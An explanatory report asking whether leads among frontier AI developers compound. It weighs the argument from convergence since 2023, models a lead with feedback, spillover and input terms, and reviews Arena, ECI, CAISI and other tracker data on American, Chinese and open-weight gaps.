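# Convergence among frontier AI developers since 2023, and whether AI leads compound

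## The argument from convergence

Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, several American and Chinese companies have built language models that score about as well as one another on standard tests, often within months of the first company to reach that level. Some commentators take this as proof that AI leads do not compound, meaning that being ahead does not help a company get further ahead. Others reply that people were still doing most of the research in those years, so the record is a poor guide to a time when AI systems do it.

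A lead compounds if being ahead makes further progress faster, so that the lead grows. If leads in AI compound, two rivals at parity have reason to fear any small delay, such as a failed training run or a month spent on safety tests, because the side that gets ahead will pull away. If they don't, losing a month sets a side back by only about a month. Governments have the same worry. In June 2026 David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Parker Whitfill, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors) could lock in such a lead, though Whitfill does not find this obvious.

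### Benchmarks, open weights and two ways of being behind

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so anyone can compare models on the same material. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of doctoral-level science questions. Much of the debate about leads relies on broader measures. Visitors to the website Arena vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings used in chess. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number.

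A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability at the time, so the group's membership can change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek scored somewhat lower, and whether they count as frontier developers depends on how close to the top a company's best model must be.

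A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese GLM-5, publishes this file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. Customers of a closed model, such as GPT-4, send their questions to the company's servers and do not receive the file.

One developer can trail another in score or in time, and the two gaps can move in different directions. Suppose each developer's best model gains 10 points a year on some scale, and in January developer A reaches 60 while developer B is at 55. The score gap is 5 points, and the time lag is six months because B reaches 60 in July. Now suppose progress doubles to 20 points a year for both. If B still reaches each score six months after A, the score gap grows to 10 points, so the developers are diverging by score but steady by time. If the score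 gap stays at 5 points, the time lag shrinks to three months.

### What people expected in 2023

When GPT-4 appeared, no other company had a model close to it. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had an Arena score of 1,322 and Google's had 1,117, according to Stanford HAI. Under the standard Elo formula, a 205-point difference means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about three times in four, ignoring ties. Fortune (2026) reported from the same survey that the best Chinese model scored below 1,000. However, the Chinese entry at the start of Stanford's chart, ChatGLM-6B, was a small model, and the gap between the two countries' largest models might have been narrower. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

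Some people in the industry expected leads of this sort to last. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "totally hopeless" for small teams with limited budgets to compete with his company at training foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. He was talking about money, and in February 2025, Storyboard18 reported, he repeated that staying at the frontier is expensive and suggested that people had taken his earlier remark out of context. High costs keep out newcomers, but they don't keep out a company as rich as Google, and they don't by themselves make the leader faster.

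In a spring 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles (AIwire 2023, citing documents obtained by TechCrunch). The claim suited a company that was raising money to train such models, but it is still a clear early forecast with a specific date. Close scores in 2023 and 2024 do not contradict it, because it concerns the cycles after the 2025/26 generation, which have barely begun.

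An early statement of the contrary view came from inside Google, in an internal memo headed "We Have No Moat". The investor Warren Buffett uses "moat" to mean an advantage that keeps competitors out. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the memo on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), where Patel and Ahmad warned that it gave one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and said that the memo had circulated at Google in early April. The timeline at the end of the published text runs to 15 April, so either he kept adding to it or the date is slightly off.

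Sernau thought that outsiders working on open models would overtake Google and OpenAI. Meta had launched LLaMA in February 2023 without publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Hobbyists and university groups then improved the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on to the existing weights for around $100. These add-ons can be combined, so one person's improvement in dialogue can build on another's improvement in following instructions. Sernau reasoned that frequent, cheap improvements to small models would soon achieve more than occasional, expensive work on large ones. Sernau also thought secrecy would not help Google, since its researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them.

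The memo has held up poorly as a forecast about open models, and its evidence was thin. Sernau cited comparisons of open models with ChatGPT and Google's Bard. For the open model Vicuna, the grading was done by GPT-4, a method he called suspect. According to Stanford HAI, Arena voters in May 2023 rated Vicuna 174 points below GPT-4. In March 2026, the best open-weight model still trailed the best closed one by 49 points.

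The memo's other claim, that OpenAI would struggle to keep its edge, held up better. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, Simon Willison (2024) counted four models from Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Inflection that had appeared within four weeks and scored near or above GPT-4. A month earlier he would have counted none. All four were closed, so the companies that ended OpenAI's long lead were not the outsiders Sernau had in mind.

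### The argument in four premises

After that month the top place on the ECI changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and observers began to treat the closeness of the leading models as evidence about AI in general. The plainest version of this argument is a post of 9 August 2025 by Sacks, who was then still at the White House. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported on the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full. Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the rest behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark results and companies kept leapfrogging one another, which he thought should be impossible if a take-off were under way.

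Other writers have argued along similar lines, with different emphases. Put together and tightened, the argument runs:

1. Frontier developers have converged since 2023.
2. Converging scores mean converging capability.
3. If leads compounded, the gaps between developers would have widened in these years.
4. Whatever let followers catch up will go on working.

Therefore leads in AI do not compound, and parity between rivals tends to restore itself.

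Without premise 4, the argument shows only that leads did not compound between 2023 and 2026. Premise 4 adds that catching up will continue, which turns this finding into a forecast. It also supports the idea that parity restores itself. The finding that leads did not compound is not enough to show this, because a lead could stay the same size indefinitely.

The claim that developers have converged is the least disputed of the four, but some of the apparent convergence comes from selection. A company that falls far enough behind no longer counts as a frontier developer, so the remaining group looks closely matched. The vendors on Willison's March 2024 list illustrate this. Two years later, Anthropic led the Arena ranking, with Google 9 points behind it and Mistral 87 points behind. Inflection had dropped out within two weeks of his post, when Microsoft more or less absorbed it. xAI, which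 was not on the list, had risen to second place.

People who argue from convergence often infer capability from benchmark scores without explaining the step. Sacks, for example, infers from benchmark results that capabilities are more decentralised than many predicted. Yet he observes that the models are growing more specialised, in areas such as coding and mathematics. Two models with quite different strengths can have the same average score.

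The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that compounding would have shown up as wider gaps. The observation behind it comes from Ramez Naam, who wrote in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* in 2026 that no AI company has demonstrated that it can turn a lead in capability, market share or usage into faster progress. This goes further than Sacks's point, which was directed against a rapid take-off. A rapid take-off would open an obvious gap. A lead that grew by a few per cent a year would also be compounding, but the usual changes in ranking after new releases could hide it for a long time. The absence of a runaway winner is therefore good evidence against rapid compounding but much weaker evidence against slow compounding.

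The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) is the most careful advocate of the claim that followers will keep catching up. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that some force, perhaps staff poaching, rumour or reverse engineering, had "so far" cancelled any runaway advantage that a single company might have had. He expects the same with what he sees as the next large advance, continual learning, which is a model's ability to keep learning on the job as a person does. He expects one company to make a start on it and others to work out from the product how it was done, then soon copy it and improve it a little. He calls his expectation of fierce competition a prior, and he does not claim to know which force is at work. Sacks also hedged, writing that the race was highly dynamic and that the picture could change.

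### The reply from timing

The main reply is that the record predates automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI rather than just assisting people. Sacks's opponents had this mechanism in mind. A company with the best model could use it to do better research than its rivals, and so build an even better model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that humans drove every step of AI development for most of its history. The company now hands a growing share of the work to AI systems, but none of them can yet design and develop its own successor unaided.

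If that is right, the mechanism was missing or weak during most of those years, so the gaps would not have widened even if leads compound once it is in place. The reply is therefore an objection to premise 3. Someone who makes it can accept that developers have converged and that their models are about equally capable, but deny that this shows whether leads compound.

Sacks's post contains some support for this objection, though he did not intend it. He lists as good news that AI models set no objectives of their own, need heavy prompting and produce output that people must check. A critic can accept all of this and reply that nobody should expect a runaway leader under those conditions. A reader commenting on Patel's website made a related point about the words "so far". The reader argued that progress in algorithms had until then largely been progress in data that everyone could get, and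 that this may not last.

The reply does not fully refute premise 3, because a lead could also compound without automated research. A popular chatbot gives its developer more conversations to train on, and a strong model can generate synthetic data (training text written by a machine) for its successor. Both routes were open in the years after GPT-4, and Patel finds that they did very little to reduce competition between companies. The record since 2023 is fair evidence against compounding by those routes, but it is evidence against compounding through research by AI systems only to the extent that such research was already under way.

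## What a compounding lead would look like

The statistician I. J. Good described how AI could speed up its own development in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

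*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why using AI to design better AI might not make progress accelerate. Each new system could be so much harder to design than the last that progress slows even as the designer improves. Research could also be held up by a shortage of something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as chips. The nine economists avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical results because people use it to mean different things. Two of them explain this in a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or for research that needs no people. The economists instead ask how strong the feedback is.

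### How progress can speed itself up

Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research and apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which they write as A. A doubles when new methods let a developer train an equally good model with half the computing. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

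In Jones's model, A's yearly improvement depends on the number of researchers and on A itself. Past discoveries can make new ones easier to find, because they give researchers better tools, or harder, because the easy ideas have already been found. Cunningham and colleagues report that the second effect has clearly been stronger in industries from farming to semiconductors. Steady growth in those industries has taken more and more research effort.

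With AI, better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. The feedback strength, ε, combines this loop with the direct effect in Jones's model. ε is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in A rises when A is 1% higher and outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stay the same.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the yearly improvement by 0.4%. It also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.2%. This indirect effect adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4%, for a total of 0.8%, so ε is 0.8. If models become twice as useful to research, the indirect effect doubles to 0.8% and ε rises to 1.2.

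The dividing line for ε is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If A is 1% higher and the yearly improvement is also 1% higher, A grows at the same percentage rate as before. If the yearly improvement is more than 1% higher, the growth rate rises. Increasing returns here means that ε is above 1, so a higher level of AI technology raises its own growth rate, with other inputs fixed.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes eight months and inputs stay constant. If ε is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the third takes sixteen months. Progress continues but keeps slowing. If ε is exactly 1, every doubling takes eight months. If ε is 1.5, the third doubling takes four months and later ones are shorter still. This is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that speeds up with no increase in outside inputs. Taken literally, this case implies infinitely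 many doublings in about 27 months.

It shouldn't be taken literally, because ε is unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that it is good at, and progress then slows until the other parts improve. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps and AI makes only one of them cheaper. Once that step costs almost nothing, further reductions save very little. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

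Computing power for experiments may be another limit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, extra AI researchers soon stop adding much, and growth explodes only if ideas become so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans would have been enough to cause the explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. They fitted two versions of their model to data on four developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version, thinking replaced computing easily, and in the other it hardly did. They could not determine which version is right because they had only 27 observations and the data involved a good deal of guesswork.

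So it remains open how high ε could go, though Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation puts the feedback so far below the threshold.

### Adding a rival

Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That claim involves at least two developers, whereas ε describes one. Whitfill and Wu write a separate research equation for each company, but none includes anything learned from a rival. The extension to two developers below is this report's own illustration, not a published result, although two papers from 2026 contain close parallels.

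The lead, x, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's algorithmic efficiency to the follower's. It is 0 when the two are equally efficient and about 0.1 when the leader is 10% more efficient. The logarithm is convenient because the rate of change of x is then the leader's growth rate minus the follower's.

If two developers have equal inputs and neither copies the other, each one's efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to A raised to the power ε − 1. The leader's growth rate divided by the follower's is therefore their efficiency ratio raised to the same power, or about 1 + (ε − 1)x for a small lead x. If the follower grows at a yearly rate g, the leader's rate is higher by about (ε − 1)gx. With ε at 1.5, for instance, a leader that is 10% ahead grows at about 1.05 times the follower's rate.

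The follower may also learn from the leader. Parker Whitfill gives an example in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, and a fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower ends up ahead without having paid to train GPT-6 through GPT-8. Most spillover would be less dramatic. If spillover closes the lead, x, at a yearly rate σ, it removes σx a year. A bigger lead leaves more to copy, so spillover reduces it by more.

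Finally, the leader may simply have more staff or chips. Let d be the amount that these add to its yearly growth compared with the follower's. The three parts together give:

dx/dt = [(ε − 1)g − σ]x + d

A small chance lead fades if the expression in square brackets is negative and grows if it is positive. In the positive case, the lead itself causes the growth, even if both sides have the same inputs. Here, a lead "runs away" when it grows in this way.

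### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which gives g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. There is no comparable measurement of σ. If spillover alone would halve a lead in six months, then σ = ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.39.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar figure using a different method. In his model of a leading and a following country, the follower closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month through diffusion, which would halve the gap in about six and a half months. However, he fitted this rate to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than to observed data. The similarity between the figures therefore shows only that the assumption matches what some forecasters imagine.

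With these values, a lead compounds only if (ε − 1) × 1.10 is greater than 1.39, which requires ε above about 2.26. Self-sustaining acceleration requires only that ε exceed 1. If ε were between 1 and 2.26, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, but a small lead between two equally equipped developers would still shrink.

The threshold depends heavily on both assumptions, and automated AI research could change both. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because humans would no longer hold the important secrets. The threshold would drop to about 1.32 if σ fell to a quarter of its value, or to about 1.42 if g tripled instead. The table also shows how a small lead would change with ε at 1.5, equal inputs and a constant g.

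| Case | g | σ | Lead runs away if ε exceeds | Small lead when ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.10 | 1.39 | 2.26 | halves in 10 months |
| Spillover cut to a quarter | 1.10 | 0.35 | 1.32 | doubles in 3.4 years |
| Growth tripled | 3.30 | 1.39 | 1.42 | doubles in 2.6 years |
| Both changes | 3.30 | 0.35 | 1.11 | doubles in about 6 months |

The same feedback strength can thus produce a lead that disappears within a couple of years or one that doubles twice a year. The starting value of g is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, and this alone would lower the threshold from 2.26 to 1.60.

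In the two middle cases, the lead has crossed the threshold but takes years to double, so the usual changes in ranking can hide its growth. Burtsev (2026) similarly argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that a single developer's growth looks much like ordinary acceleration just above the point at which improvements begin to amplify themselves. He also argues that fast progress doesn't prove self-amplification, because more money and more researchers can speed up progress without any change in the feedback.

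### A lead that widens and then stops

A growing gap between two developers is often taken as a sign that the lead is compounding, but it need not be. If the square bracket is negative and the leader has greater inputs, the lead settles where the leader's extra growth just makes up for what the follower gains:

steady lead = d / [σ − (ε − 1)g]

Suppose the leader's extra staff and chips add 0.2 a year to its growth. With ε at 0.5 and the starting values above, the lead settles at 0.10, which makes the leader about 11% more efficient. If ε then rises to 1.2, the lead settles at 0.17, which makes the leader about 19% more efficient. The lead grows by about 66%, mostly within the first year, and then stops growing even though ε is above 1.

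These leads would be hard to see in public scores. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. The steady lead would grow from 0.7 to 1.1 points, an increase of less than half the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. A leader with more chips would probably also train a larger model and so gain some points unrelated to algorithms.

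The lead becomes much more sensitive to ε as the threshold approaches. At ε = 2, the same advantage in inputs gives a lead of about 0.7, which means the leader is twice as efficient as the follower. The formula is only approximate for a lead that large. Still, when feedback began to matter, an observer would see only a larger gap for a given difference in spending, with no sudden break in the record.

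Spending can also widen a gap without any change in feedback. If d doubles, the steady lead doubles, whatever ε is. Showing that a lead is compounding would therefore require evidence that the gap has grown and that the growth did not come from a fall in spillover or from money, staff or chips that the leader would have had anyway.

### Why a time lag can hide all of this

Several trackers express the gap in months. Epoch AI, for example, reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A steady lag does not rule out that the leader is pulling away, because in the simplest case the lag would stay the same however strong the feedback was.

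If two developers have equal, constant inputs and there is no spillover between them, the growth of each one's A depends only on its current A. A follower that has the algorithms the leader had six months ago will therefore repeat the leader's path six months late. If the leader accelerated after reaching some level, the follower will accelerate at that level too.

The gap in scores behaves differently. The figures below assume that the leader's efficiency initially grows at 3x a year and that both sides use the same amount of training compute.

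| ε | Time lag throughout | Efficiency ratio at start | Ratio a year later | ECI gap at start | ECI gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 1.90 | 1.48 | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 6 months | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 1.62 | 2.59 | 3.2 points | 6.2 points |

With ε at 1.5, the score gap nearly doubles in a year and the lag does not move.

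With ε at 0.5, the follower gains on the leader even though it copies nothing, because the leader has slowed down on harder problems while the follower is still working on easier ones. A narrowing gap in scores therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is leaking from one developer to another, since equal inputs and diminishing returns would be enough to narrow it.

In practice, inputs have not been constant, which makes the lag even harder to interpret. If both developers' staff and chips grow in step, the follower reaches each level with more staff and chips than the leader had at that level. It then advances to the next level faster than the leader did, so the lag shrinks, again whatever the value of ε. For example, if the effect of inputs on research doubles each year, the lag roughly halves each year. A shrinking lag is therefore compatible with increasing returns and even with a widening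 gap in scores.

Gan finds the same thing in a different setting. In his model, both countries agree to stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps growing. If the follower secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months, although the gap in capability has not changed.

He also distinguishes the lag from how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. His follower starts six months behind, yet the leader can stop for twelve months. In his calibration, about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, so once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up within six months. He took the twelve months from the scenario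 as a target, so it isn't evidence about real countries. But it does show that a leader with a six-month lead doesn't necessarily lose it by spending six months on safety tests.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation represents AI technology as a single number, but a developer can be ahead in algorithms and behind in chips, and an advantage in one may help it gain an advantage in the other. RAND, an American policy research organisation, models two competing economies with separate gaps in technology quality, deployment and hardware, and in some cases capital. In its model, better technology leads to wider use, from which the leader learns how to improve the technology.

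This matters for d, which the equation treats as fixed. A better model can bring in more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think such effects already occur within individual companies. If the extra money from each unit of lead added more than σ + (1 − ε)g to the leader's growth rate, the lead would compound even with ε below 1. At the starting values and an ε of 0.5, a 10% lead would have to speed up the leader's growth by nearly a fifth, which is demanding but not absurd.

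The equation is also a linear approximation that holds only near parity. It shows whether a small lead starts to grow, but not how far a large lead would go. It also takes g as given at each moment. If ε is above 1 and inputs are fixed, g rises over time, so a lead that would not compound today might do so later. With ε constant at 1.2, the leader's growth rate would cross the threshold after a little under four years. By then the leader's efficiency would have risen about ten-thousandfold, and it seems doubtful that ε would have stayed at 1.2 throughout.

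A constant σ is probably the weakest assumption. If AI systems can do research faster, they can presumably also help a follower work out what the leader has done. If σ tripled along with g, the threshold would stay at 2.26 instead of falling to 1.42. But a leader that expected to pull away might stop selling its best model, and σ could then fall suddenly. The equation can't be used to decide between these possibilities.

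### Increasing returns without a compounding lead

These simplifications affect the numbers more than the distinction between increasing returns and a compounding lead. Increasing returns are a property of how AI research works, while a compounding lead also depends on how much rivals learn from one another and how much each has to spend. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a separate section on whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed.

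Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes the same problem for national economies. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, one that is eight times as large stays eight times as large. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger country pulls away. The article's charts assume a growth rate proportional to output, which would be an ε of 2. According to the article, one fairly convincing objection is that countries that are behind can copy technologies instead of inventing them, so the leader could probably outgrow the rest only with a concerted effort to prevent copying.

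Burtsev's equations allow improvements to pass in both directions between any number of developers. Suppose there are two identical developers and no delays, and each improvement of 1 leads to a further 0.8 at the developer that made it and 0.4 at the other, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. Neither would accelerate alone, since 0.8 is below 1. With the transfer, both accelerate, because each improvement leads to 1.2 in total. The transfer also shrinks the difference between them, because only 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 of it carries over to the next round of improvements.

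His simulations show the same contrast with three developers. When they share little, the one with the strongest internal feedback gradually pulls away. When they share a lot, no single developer has self-amplifying feedback, but the group as a whole does. The open group takes 2.8 years to get from the level he labels artificial general intelligence to the level he labels superintelligence, and the closed group takes 6.1 years. He chose all the values for illustration, so the number of years means little.

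## What the trackers have measured since 2023

Several organisations publish figures on the gaps between leading AI developers. Some compare American companies with one another, some compare Chinese models with American ones, and some compare open-weight models with closed ones. The last two comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. All three gaps shrank quickly after 2023, but not all of them kept shrinking, and the trackers disagree about whether the gap between China and the United States widened or narrowed in 2026.

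### American companies against one another

On Arena, OpenAI's 205-point lead over Google in early 2023 shrank steadily through 2024. In early 2025 the top four companies were within about 97 points, and in March 2026 they were within 22, according to Stanford HAI. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would have preferred the first company's model to the fourth's about 64% of the time in 2025 and 53% in 2026.

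The six companies Stanford HAI names in the same passage span 79 points, from Anthropic at 1,503 to DeepSeek at 1,424, though some news reports wrongly put all six within 25 points. They also aren't the top six, since ByteDance and Z.ai, two Chinese developers not on the list, both scored higher than Alibaba, which is on it.

The ECI shows a similar pattern among the American companies. Its scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In a table from May 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 4 points between first and fourth amount to less than four months of progress. The order of the four is uncertain because Epoch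 AI's ranges for their scores overlap, with GPT-5.5 Pro's running from 155.8 to 167.5 and Muse Spark's from 151.5 to 163.7.

Meta's place in that group is recent. In April 2025 its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 14 points less than OpenAI's o3, which came out ten days later. On Arena, Meta was still 168 points behind Anthropic in March 2026. Meta released Muse Spark the following month, and it scored less than 3 points below the best model on the ECI at the time. A large company had fallen well behind and returned to the leading group within a year, which would be hard if leads compounded quickly.

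No model has matched GPT-4's long lead on the ECI. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The lead changed 17 times between early 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

Companies overtook one another less often than that figure suggests, because Epoch AI measures how long each model leads, and a company can overtake its own leading model. OpenAI did so in December 2024, when o1 overtook o1-mini. The company held first place for more than six months, from September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025.

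Some changes in the lead were also too small to mean much. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the lead three weeks later with 153.7. The uncertainty range for each score is about 10 points wide, so the lead may not have changed. The two trackers also had different leaders in March 2026, when Anthropic was first on Arena and OpenAI was first on the ECI.

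Artificial Analysis (2026) tests AI models and publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests that focus on economically useful work. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51. All three trackers therefore show that several American companies have stayed close together since GPT-4 lost its lead.

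### Chinese models against American ones

Stanford HAI reports that the American lead on Arena fell from more than 300 points in early 2023 to 5 by February 2025, when OpenAI's o1 led DeepSeek-R1. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 39 points, which means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Nearly all of the narrowing happened in the first two years, and the gap has fluctuated since.

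Stanford HAI also expresses the 39 points as a lead of 2.7%. This percentage has little meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would cut it by more than a third without changing the predicted votes.

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measures how long ago the best American model was last at the level of the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, this lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old.

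At least one model had surpassed o3 by April 2026. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, against 147.3 for o3. The best American models were last at that level in November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro was released, so by Epoch AI's rule Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it appeared.

The gap between American and Chinese models, measured in ECI points, narrowed from late 2023 to early 2025 and then widened. Alibaba's Qwen-14B was about 14 points below GPT-4 in September 2023, and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, was about 9 points below it in November. DeepSeek-R1 was only about 3 points below o1 in January 2025, but Kimi K2.6 was nearly 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro in late May 2026. That was close to the gap in late 2023, but American models were improving much faster by 2026, so 8 points represented fewer months of progress.

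Stanford HAI and Epoch AI disagree about whether China has ever been ahead. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. According to Epoch AI, only American models have led the ECI since 2023. They use different measures, so both could be right, but Stanford HAI's own evidence is weak. It reports in one place that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model and in another that DeepSeek-R1 surpassed it, while the score it gives for February 2025 puts DeepSeek-R1 5 points behind. Chinese models have since come first in narrower rankings. Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding table in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. On the ECI and the Intelligence Index, which cover a wider range of tasks, American models have led throughout, according to the published scores.

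CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, scores models as an examiner might score students. Each model has one number for ability, θ, and each task has one number for difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the ability of 35 models by finding the values that best fitted their results on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then converted ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

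In April 2026 the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested a lag of only two months, so the measured lag depends heavily on which tests are used.

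Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. China appears to have gained two months in about two months, but at least part of the gain probably came from changes CAISI made to its tests between the two reports. The GLM-5.2 report leaves out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. On the benchmarks common to both reports, GLM-5.2 clearly beat DeepSeek V4 Pro only in cyber tasks. Elsewhere it was at most about two percentage points better, and on two benchmarks it did slightly worse.

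Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, tracks the gap between American and Chinese models on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace the questions so that models can't have trained on them. In July 2026 it put the American lead at a record low of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

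Chinese models were close behind Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index for much of 2026. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 when it was released in February, compared with 53 for Claude Opus 4.6. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 in August, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, far ahead of the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September.

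### Open-weight models against closed ones

Stanford HAI reports that the Arena gap between the best closed and open models fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The gap widened again as closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and was 49 points in March 2026. At those gaps, voters would have preferred the closed model about 73% of the time in 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 57% in 2026.

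The near-tie of 2024 came when the leaders were not improving much. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis pointed out that OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. The highest ECI score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. It has risen 14 points a year since then.

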